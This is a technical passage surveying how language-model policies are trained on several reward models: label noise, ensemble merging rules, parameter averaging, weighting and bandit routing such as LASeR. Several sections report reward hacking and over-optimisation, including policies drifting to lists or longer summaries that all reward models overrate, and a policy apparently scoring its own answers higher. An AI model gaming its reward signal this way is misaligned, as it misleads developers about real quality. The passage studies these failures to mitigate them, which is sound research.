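With no reversed labels, the best margin is infinite, and even a few reversed labels make it finite. When more than 50% of labels are reversed, the best margin is negative and the policy learns the wrong order. Real training stops long before margins get this large, so the direction matters more than the exact size.

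Suppose a developer picks one of four reward models at random for each label. If only one of the four chooses wrongly, $q$ is 25% and the margin is still about 11 in the right direction. The labels cancel out only when the models split two-two. If three of the four are wrong, the policy learns the wrong preference.

Experiments with deliberately reversed labels are mostly consistent with this, but they differ on the size of the damage. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), which averaged results over ten runs, DPO's win rate on Anthropic's HH data fell from 84.5% with the original labels to 81.8% with 20% reversed and 79.6% with 40% reversed. On a second dataset, it fell from 60.3% to 58.3% and 55.5%. *ROPO* (2024) reports a much larger drop for DPO, up to 14.4% with 20% reversed. Its policies trained on noisy labels were generally worse after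 the second and third passes through the data than after the first, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) finds that the win rate drops steeply as noise approaches 50%. Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise, but fell below 50% when the labels were completely random. This is worse than the formula predicts, since a margin of zero would leave the policy where it started. A finite set of random labels doesn't cancel out exactly, so training still moves the policy, but in no useful direction.

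Reward models make systematic mistakes. One that overrates long answers will do so on thousands of pairs, and the resulting wrong labels reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. Experiments that reverse labels at random may therefore understate the harm. However, the 2024 noise study compared three kinds of noise and found that they did similar damage at the same noise rate.

### Whether ensembles train worse policies

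Nguyen and colleagues trained policies with each of their four reward models alone and with several ensembles. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, StrategyQA (commonsense questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Source of the labels | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 71.83 | 56.22 |
| One reward model, average of the four | 73.62 | 58.22 |
| Average of the four scores | 73.65 | 57.22 |
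| One reward model, top of RewardBench (Zephyr) | 74.87 | 59.30 |
| One reward model, best in hindsight (Qwen) | 75.13 | Not reported |
| Pairs on which the rankings agree most | 75.41 | 59.09 |

With Llama, averaging the four reward models' scores did no worse than picking one of the models at random, but it scored about 1.5 points lower than picking the best one. With Mistral, averaging scored one point lower than the single models did on average, though it still beat no preference training. The Mistral gap is probably real, because when Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of the other Llama runs with five random seeds, results on each test typically varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

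Besides conflict, another possible cause is that the four scores have no common scale, which can distort their average. The method in the table's last row uses the same four reward models but compares only their rankings. It beats score averaging by almost 2 points with both policies, and with Llama it also beats each reward model used alone.

That method also samples 100 pairs per prompt and keeps the 10 with the most agreement, whereas the other methods keep 10 at random. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates that human annotators tend to agree when one answer is clearly better. If the same holds for reward models, favoring agreement also favors easy pairs. The method's lead could come from the ranking, from the easier pairs, or from leaving out conflicts.

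Nguyen and colleagues reply that scale can't be the whole explanation, because their method of choosing one reward model per batch also beats the ranking method, by 0.91 points with Llama. This shows that choosing can work better than combining, but not that conflict caused the difference.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from their WildChat experiments, where the reward models disagreed more. They compared each Llama policy with the same opponent, a policy trained by their own method. The opponent won 56% to 67% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model, but 73% with the policy trained on averaged scores. So averaging seems to have done worse than any of the single reward models.

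Scale and length may have contributed here too. Averaging log-probabilities preserves what the four scores have in common, such as a penalty for longer text, and dilutes what each model learned on its own. With another pool of reward models on the same prompts, the ranking method did almost as well as the best single model, losing 57.2% of comparisons to the opponent, while the best single model lost 56.3%. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't ruin an ensemble on mixed prompts.

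Wu and Lu used stronger reward models and majority votes, which avoid the problem of scale. In the table, the three chat columns give win rates against the starting policy, so 50 means no improvement. The last two columns give accuracy.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, average of the four | 59.4 | 53.8 | 62.4 | 73.9 | 56.5 |
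| One reward model, best on each test | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote, with less weight on contested pairs | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| A random reward model for each pair | 58.4 | 52.5 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 |

The vote beats the average single model on four tests and ties on MT-Bench, but trails the best model on all five. The worked example had the same ranking. Giving contested pairs less weight helps on four tests, though on three of them by a point or less. The 2.5-point gain on MT-Bench amounts to two of its 80 prompts. If contested pairs were seriously harming training, reducing their weight should have helped more.

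Random switching, in the last row, comes closest in either paper to testing contradictory labels. It scored 0.4 to 1.3 points below the average single model on every test. Wu and Lu also ran a smaller version of the experiment on 2,939 pairs with known labels. Random switching gave the right label 84.5% of the time, slightly more often than the average single model, but the policy trained on its labels still scored 0.3 to 1.5 points below the average on all five tests. The majority vote was right 85.6% of the time and trained a policy about as good as those from single models of similar accuracy.

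This pattern suggests that inconsistent labels themselves do slight harm, which voting avoids by resolving the conflict before training. But the gaps are small, and Wu and Lu give no margins of error. In Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning experiments, choosing a random reward model for each batch beat the average single model by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.1 with Mistral. However, the random-choice runs lasted 25 rounds and the single-model runs only 10, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

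Except for score averaging with Mistral and on WildChat, ensembles in these two papers do worse mainly when compared with the best single model, which a developer may not be able to identify in advance. Neither paper isolates conflict as the cause of the worse results. An experiment to isolate it would hold constant the share of wrong labels, the difficulty of the pairs and the amount of training, and vary only whether the labels contradict each other.

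### Random rewards that still improve the policy

Comparing a trained policy with the untrained one can also hide the damage from bad labels. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models by reinforcement learning with correct, random and deliberately incorrect rewards. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and on Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical operations.

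| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Llama-3.1-8B, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 26.4 | 60.8 | 70.0 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's maths score by 16.7 points, more than half the gain from correct rewards, but lowered Llama's by 5.7 points. A developer who tested an ensemble of badly conflicting reward models by training Qwen on maths could therefore see a large improvement and conclude that the conflict is harmless.

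One possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But neither model could complete any of the Operation problems this way, and random rewards still improved both models on them.

Wu and colleagues argue that the effect of training depends on whether the model can already do the task. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. When a model often finds the right answer within a few tries, training may bring out that ability even if the reward carries no information. On harder logic puzzles, which Qwen and Llama rarely solved, only correct rewards gave large gains. On one set of these puzzles, Qwen's score rose from 1.5 to 10.2 with random rewards and to 42.6 with correct rewards. Llama's score fell from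 0.8 to zero with random rewards.

The experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show that DPO behaves the same way. But Wu and Lu's results on GSM8K look similar. Their weakest reward model raised the policy's score by 5.2 points and their strongest by 6.9, so most of the gain didn't depend on which one they used. A developer can estimate how much conflict between reward models hurts training by adding two runs, one with random labels and one with labels from a verifier, and seeing where the ensemble's result falls between them.

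## Combining several reward models into one signal

A developer who trains on several reward models needs a rule for merging their scores into one reward or one label. Two rules can produce opposite labels from the same scores, so the merging rule may cause some of the harm that people attribute to conflicting reward models.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose model A scores two answers 3.0 and 2.0, and model B scores them 0.1 and 0.9. The raw sums are 3.1 and 2.9, so the first answer wins. But A's scores for answers to the same prompt usually have a standard deviation of 4, while B's have a standard deviation of 0.4. A's gap of 1.0 is a quarter of its standard deviation, and B's gap of 0.8 is twice its standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations, the second answer wins by 2 − 0.25, or 1.75.

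The standardised score of model $i$ is

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\tau_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores. Subtracting the mean lowers both answers' scores equally, so it is the division that reverses the result. Developers should measure the spread within prompts, because shifts in a model's zero between prompts would inflate a spread measured across them.

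Standardising assumes that B's scores are close together only because B uses smaller units. It may instead be that B barely distinguishes these answers, in which case dividing by 0.4 amplifies noise. The raw sum could even be the better choice if both are accurate Bradley-Terry models. In that case, A's gap means 73% of annotators would prefer the first answer and B's gap means 69% would prefer the second, so A's evidence is slightly stronger.

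A developer can test whether equal score gaps mean equal differences in quality by checking, on labelled pairs, how often the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one at each size of gap. If they don't, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, recommend fitting each model's scores to a common target. The data for this fitting should not be used in training or final testing. They also warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself make them safe to add.

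### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to merge the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The mean works well when the models' errors are independent, because the errors then partly cancel. The minimum avoids overrating an answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The variance penalty lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it, and $\lambda$ controls how much. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from five models, with $\lambda$ = 0.5.

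| Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, one model scores the answer far too high, so the mean ranks it above the answer that every model scores 3. The minimum and the penalty avoid this mistake. In the third row, one model scores the answer far below the others, and the minimum and the penalty both mark it down. That is correct if the low score reflects a flaw that the other models missed, but not if the low-scoring model is bad at this kind of task.

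The cautious rules also require the models' scores to share a zero point. In the example with models A and B, both of B's scores are below both of A's, so the minimum always comes from B and A has no effect. The variance penalty counts a constant difference between two models' scores as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the reward model's training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

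Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde{R} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\right)$$

This approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The table's $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1, for which the exact formula gives 2.2 in the second row and 1.6 in the third. The variance penalty's score of −4 is lower than any of the five scores, so it exaggerates the risk. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

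They suggest using the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty, which would save the developer from tuning $\lambda$. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the suggested $\lambda$ is 50, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.1 that Coste and colleagues used in one of their earlier reinforcement learning experiments. Hahami and colleagues think a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for poorly calibrated variances. An ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. With five members, the typical error is about 71%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members.

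### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the setup of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for true quality and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The team trained five small reward models on those labels, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version, the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

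In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with reversed labels (the abstract gives 70%). When labels were noisy, averaging the reward models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum score or penalising variance did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The mean did worse than the cautious rules, apparently because the policy moved towards answers that some of the models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

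Ensembles of four or five did about equally well, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

These results may be too favourable, because the gold model that scored the answers had also produced the training labels. Apart from the random reversals, the labels contained no errors for the reward models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human preferences, with the 25 T5 reward models described earlier. Some of their ensembles combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined five that shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed for preference training.

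In a best-of-n test, summaries chosen by averaging the scores of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with five reward models that shared pretraining, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. The three methods ranked the same way in reinforcement learning. The gold-style score fell late in training most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, where it fell only for the smallest models. Over-optimisation appeared greater when measured by PaLM 2, an independent judge, than by the T5 judge, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles.

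The two papers disagree about the best rule. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall than the other rules. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In the same tests, the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. Even the smallest T5 models in those tests, with 220 million parameters, were five times the size of the models that Coste and colleagues used most.

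### Errors that all members share

No rule for combining reward models can remove an error that all of them make. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble to train a chat policy for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was factual consistency with the source. The same shifts appeared with single reward models. The policy had moved to answers unlike any in the training data, and on those answers all the reward models were wrong in the same direction.

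Afrin and Shihab give a formula for this limit. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a shared error $c$ and an error of its own, $u$, with all these errors independent of one another. For an ensemble of $J$ models,

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding models shrinks only the second part of the mean's error. Disagreement doesn't depend on $c$ at all, so a variance penalty can't detect a shared error. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is worth

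$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer cannot detect an error that all the reward models share by looking only at their scores. If every model overrates lists by 2 points, the scores look exactly as they would if lists really were 2 points better. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a verifier or human labels. One outside source isn't enough to measure the shared error, because its own mistakes would look like shared errors. Two sources, such as a verifier and a judge that isn't in the ensemble, are enough if their mistakes are unrelated.

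A small error shared by the reward models matters more as optimisation becomes stronger. In best-of-n sampling, suppose the ensemble's errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution. Then the ensemble overrates the winning answer on average by at most $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations of its error, plus any constant offset for the prompt. This bound, before the offset, is about 2.4 standard deviations for n = 16 and 3.7 for n = 1,000.

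Other recent work also finds that averaging reward models can help but can still fail. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, the gains from training on it carry over to true quality, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen policy on school maths problems, using the average verdict of four models from different families as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

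Using different model families therefore didn't prevent over-optimisation there. However, one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, while the other three stayed fixed. Some of the increase in reward may have come from the policy giving its own answers higher scores without those answers improving.

### Majority votes and unanimous pairs

A majority vote picks as better the answer that more than half of the models score higher. It uses only the order of each model's scores, so the models don't need to share a zero or unit. Like the mean, it works when the models are about equally accurate and their errors don't overlap much. It gives a tie in the example with A and B, so the developer needs an odd number of models or a rule for breaking ties.

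A vote also discards the size of each score gap, so it suits DPO but not reinforcement learning. It may not produce a ranking either. Suppose three models rank three answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y from best to worst. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. A policy trained on all three pairs would get labels that no ranking can satisfy, and best-of-n would have no winner.

A stricter rule keeps a pair only if all the models prefer the same answer. In the earlier example of three models with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 60% and independent errors, all three are right on 28.8% of pairs and all three are wrong on 3.2%, so the rule keeps 32% of the pairs. Of the labels it keeps, 90% are correct, compared with 74.4% for the majority vote, which keeps every pair.

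The rule discards two thirds of the data, so the developer has to sample and score about three times as many pairs to make up for it. The pairs that remain also tend to be the easy ones. If the two weaker models always make the same mistakes, the rule keeps 56% of the pairs, but only 86% of those labels are right. More agreement can therefore mean less accurate labels. Disagreement isn't a dependable sign of error either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes.

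### Requiring an acceptable score on every quality

When reward models measure different qualities, a mean lets a very high score on one make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a rule that favours answers that are acceptable on every quality. For each quality, they choose a reference answer and call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$. The merged reward is the sum of the logarithms:

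$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, $u$ is the log-probability that the answer is good on every quality. The table shows a worked example from the paper.

| | Good on the first quality | Good on the second quality | Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | Good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
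| Balanced answer | 90% | 90% | 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 | 81% |
| Lopsided answer | 45% | 99% | −0.2 + 4.6 = 4.4 | 45% |

The two answers have the same raw sum. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the transformed sum raises the balanced answer's probability 1.8 times as much as the lopsided one's.

If the lopsided answer's second probability rose to 99.5%, its raw sum would be 5.1 and it would beat the balanced answer, although it would still be good on both qualities only 45% of the time. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a type of reward hacking in which the policy that maximises the merged reward is truly worse than another policy with a lower merged reward. The definition covers cases like this one, where neither reward model has made a mistake, because it describes the merged reward rather than any single reward model.

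The transformation also reduces the benefit of raising scores that are already very high. If one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance, the raw score increases the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of about ten, while the transformed score increases it by only about 1%.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with two 220-million-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities. They compared the rule with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. The transformed sum won more often in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It was ahead even when the policy had barely moved from its starting point, before over-optimisation could have much effect, so requiring both qualities seems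 to help in itself.

If the reference is too low, nearly every answer passes and the policy stops improving, while a reference that is too high makes the formula behave like the raw sum. In a test on helpfulness alone, using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than no transformation, as expected when scores have no fixed zero. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained small models to predict the reference from them, which adds computation.

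A reference score gives the reward models a common zero but not a common unit. For example, with references of 2.5 for model A and 0.5 for model B, each halfway between that model's scores for the two answers, the first answer still has the higher transformed sum. The rule also assumes that every quality is relevant to every prompt. If the pool contains a reward model for stories, a maths proof has to score well on that model too.

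### Averaging the models' parameters

Every rule so far requires running all the reward models on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. They start several training runs from the same pretrained model, vary the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate, and then average the results:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

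where $\phi_i$ holds all the parameters of model $i$. The developer pays for $M$ training runs but scores answers with a single model.

Averaging parameters usually ruins neural networks, because two networks can store the same skill in different places. It works here because the shared pretraining keeps the models close enough that averaging them also produces a good model. A developer therefore can't merge a Llama-based reward model with a Qwen-based one this way. The method also doesn't work for models that differ in pretraining seed, although such models made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

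With clean labels, averaging the parameters of two models gave about the same accuracy as averaging their scores. With 25% of the training labels reversed, the parameter-averaged model fitted fewer wrong labels and did slightly better on unfamiliar summaries. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified network. If a share $p$ of the training runs learns some feature, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts about 20 times as much as one that 20% of runs learn, versus 4.5 times with averaged scores. Quirks that a model picks up from wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so averaging parameters reduces their influence.

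A policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. Merging ten models delayed over-optimisation further than merging six, but didn't raise the peak. The same language model judged these comparisons and labelled the reward models' training pairs, so the test wouldn't reveal errors in that model's preferences. The team lacked the computing power to try score averaging with more than two models. WARM with two models still beat it. WARM with six beat it by much more, but that comparison isn't fair because the number of models differed.

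Other methods save computation by sharing most of the network between ensemble members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared model and reports less over-optimisation than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles, whose members each have their own small set of added weights, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in the scoring layer. Sharing more of the network leaves less room for members to make different mistakes.

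### Giving the models different weights

A weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, lets better reward models count for more. If the scores are on a common scale, the weights that minimise the error depend on how large each model's errors are and how strongly the errors correlate between models. Afrin and Shihab give the general formula, in which the weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

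Suppose a specialist reward model's errors have a variance of 1 and a generalist's have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 0.8 for the specialist and 0.2 for the generalist, and the combined error has a variance of 0.8. Equal weights give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the specialist alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the generalist is zero.

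Setting these weights requires knowing the reward models' errors. The developer can't identify those from scores alone, and so needs trusted labels for each kind of task. The weights can also become outdated, because the reward models' agreement changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Learning the weights during training would therefore require a steady supply of labels for the policy's latest answers. Choosing weights that maximise the merged reward would defeat the purpose, because it would favour whichever model scored the current answers most generously.

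Giving a quality more weight in the reward doesn't always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce formal descriptions of business processes. One version of the reward put 60% of the weight on correct syntax, yet the syntax score was only 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version. The policy had come to produce a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. Weighting failed completely for a Llama policy but partly worked for a Qwen one, so developers need to test weights on the policy they plan to train.

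### Similar models and pools of specialists

Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Ramé et al. each combined reward models trained for the same task on the same data. In a pool of specialist reward models, by contrast, most members may have little to contribute on any one task.

Two hypothetical pools of four reward models illustrate the difference. In the first, each model scores the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2. In the second, a specialist always scores the right answer exactly 1 point higher, while the other three produce random gaps that are unrelated to which answer is right and have a standard deviation of 1. The random errors and gaps are normally distributed.

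| Pool | Best single model is right | Mean is right, independent errors | Mean is right, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar models | 69% | 84% | 74% |
| One specialist and three others | 100% | 72% | 63% |

For the first pool, of similar models, "overlapping" errors means errors with a correlation of 0.5. For the second, it means that the three models other than the specialist always produce the same random gap. Averaging the similar models improves on using one of them, even when their errors overlap. In the second pool, averaging turns a perfect signal into a poor one because it mixes the specialist's scores with noise.

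Other ways of combining the models also lose some of the specialist's signal. If the specialist were always right and the other three models guessed at random, a majority vote with ties broken by coin flip would be right about 69% of the time. Keeping only the pairs on which all four models agree would leave only correct labels, but would discard seven pairs in eight. If the models shared their pretraining, their parameters could be averaged, but this could be worse than averaging scores because it weakens whatever only one model has learned. Standardising the scores before adding them can also make the result worse. If the other three models gave tiny raw score gaps because they couldn't tell the answers apart, the raw sum would mostly follow the specialist, but the standardised sum would give all four models equal influence.

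Wu and Lu's majority votes followed the same pattern, beating the best single reward model only where all four models were about equally accurate. Ensembles are good at reducing the random errors of similar models. When the models are specialists, the developer first needs to know which one is reliable for each prompt.

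## Choosing one reward model for each prompt

A developer with several specialized reward models can pick one for each prompt instead of merging their scores. This is called routing. It keeps other models' scores from diluting the specialist's signal, and each answer needs a score from only one model. Choosing the right model is hard because the developer usually has no correct labels for the prompts the policy is training on.

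### Routing as a bandit problem

LASeR, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, treats routing as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In routing, the reward models are the machines. After using one to label a batch of answers, the developer can see how training went with those labels, but not how it would have gone with another model's labels.

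A router that always picks the reward model with the best record so far may get stuck with one that did well early on by chance, but continuing to try all of them equally means spending much of the training on poor labels. Bandit algorithms balance these risks. In a contextual bandit, the router also receives some information before each choice, so it can learn that one reward model suits maths and another suits stories.

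LASeR uses a contextual bandit algorithm called LinUCB. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 16 prompts. For each prompt, the policy computes an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. The average embedding of the batch is the context, $c$.
2. Calculate the LinUCB score of every reward model $k$ and choose the model with the highest:

$$\text{score}_k = c^\top \theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}, \qquad \theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k$$

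3. Sample answers, label preference pairs with the chosen reward model and update the policy with DPO, as in the single-model loop described earlier.
4. Turn the training loss into feedback $f$ between 0 and 1, where a lower loss gives higher feedback. Losses among the best fifth so far get 1, those among the worst fifth get 0, and the rest fall in between.
5. Update the chosen reward model's records by adding $cc^\top$ to $A_k$ and $f c$ to $b_k$.

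The term $c^\top\theta_k$ predicts the feedback for this batch from the feedback on earlier ones. The square root measures how uncertain that prediction is, and it is large when reward model $k$ has labelled few batches like this one. A larger $\alpha$ makes the router more likely to try such a model.

Suppose there are two reward models and the context is always the number 1. In this example, each $A$ starts at 1 and each $b$ at 0, though LASeR starts $b$ at random values. Reward model 1 labels one batch and gets feedback of 0.8. Its $A$ becomes 2 and its $b$ becomes 0.8, so its $\theta$ is 0.4 and its score is 0.4 + 0.707$\alpha$. Reward model 2 is untried, so its score is $\alpha$.

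With $\alpha$ = 1, options 1 and 2 score 1.107 and 1, so the router picks option 1 again. With $\alpha$ = 2, they score 1.814 and 2, so it picks option 2. If option 2 then gets feedback of only 0.3, its score falls to 0.15 + 1.414 = 1.564, and the router goes back to option 1. The prediction for option 1 is 0.4 rather than 0.8 because the starting value of $A$ acts like one earlier batch with feedback of zero.

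Longer context vectors let the router learn about different kinds of prompt separately. If every maths batch had the context (1, 0) and every story batch (0, 1), feedback on maths would leave the scores for stories unchanged. Real embeddings overlap, so what the router learns about one kind of prompt partly carries over to others.

LASeR chooses a reward model for each batch, although its abstract describes choosing one for each instance. Nguyen and colleagues also tried single-prompt batches, which worked about as well but took longer.

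### LASeR's results on reasoning tests

The table shows accuracy for the Llama-3-8B policy. The "best on each test" row gives the highest score that any one of the four reward models reached alone on that test.

| Source of the labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random reward model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Qwen, the best single reward model | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
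| Best single reward model on each test | 84.79 | 73.16 | 67.53 | 75.16 |
| LASeR with LinUCB | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR with Exp3, which ignores the prompts | 85.58 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 76.39 |

LASeR beats the best single reward model by 1.2 points. Its results on each test varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points over five random seeds, so the gain is probably real. LASeR averaged 60.74 with a Mistral-7B policy, compared with 59.30 for Zephyr, the reward model a user would pick from the RewardBench ranking.

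But matching reward models to prompts doesn't seem to explain the gain on these tests. Choosing the best reward model for each test adds only 0.03 points to Qwen's average. Exp3, a bandit algorithm that tracks each reward model's overall record and doesn't use the prompts, does as well as LinUCB. The gain may come from avoiding the weak reward models and mixing labels from several decent ones, so that the policy never trains for long on one model's mistakes. Switching at random between only Qwen and Zephyr, the two best models, would test this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

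NeuralUCB, a more flexible bandit that replaces the linear prediction with a small neural network, did slightly better, averaging 76.83. But it took 10.3 hours to train, compared with 5.9 for LinUCB.

Choosing a reward model with LinUCB added only 1.27 seconds per batch, while updating the policy took about 36 seconds. On GSM8K, averaging all four reward models' scores took about twice as long as LASeR, and cycling through the reward models in a fixed order took about three times as long. The fixed-order runs probably took longer mostly because they lasted 25 rounds, while LASeR's lasted 10. Routing doesn't save time compared with using one fixed reward model of similar size, which also scores each answer once.

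For tasks with long documents, LASeR picks a reward model to choose the best of several answers, without training the policy. With Llama, it scored 37.5 on questions about a single document, compared with 35.1 for always using the Zephyr reward model. With Mistral, the two methods differed by at most 0.4 points on all four kinds of task.

### Which reward models LASeR chose for chat prompts

The opponent in the WildChat comparisons described earlier was the policy trained with LASeR. It beat every policy trained on a single reward model, and its win rate ranged from 56% against the policy trained with Zephyr to 67% against the one trained with OLMo. It won 71.5% of comparisons against a policy whose reward model changed in a fixed order and 78.3% against one whose reward model changed at random.

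On these prompts, switching reward models at random did more damage than using the worst one throughout, which supports the claim that conflicting signals degrade training. But the random runs were again longer, so over-optimisation could be part of the reason.

For creative prompts, LASeR used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. For maths prompts, it used Qwen about half the time and rarely used OLMo or Eurus. These choices fit the models' RewardBench scores, where Qwen is strong in reasoning and weak in everyday chat. LASeR learned the models' strengths from the training loss, without using those scores.

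The experiment made this easier than usual. A separate classifier had already sorted the WildChat prompts into creative writing, analysis, coding, factual questions and maths, and Nguyen and colleagues filled each batch from one category. LASeR therefore had to learn which reward model suited each category, but didn't have to recognise the categories in mixed batches. A developer with such a classifier could run a separate Exp3 bandit for each category and wouldn't need embeddings.

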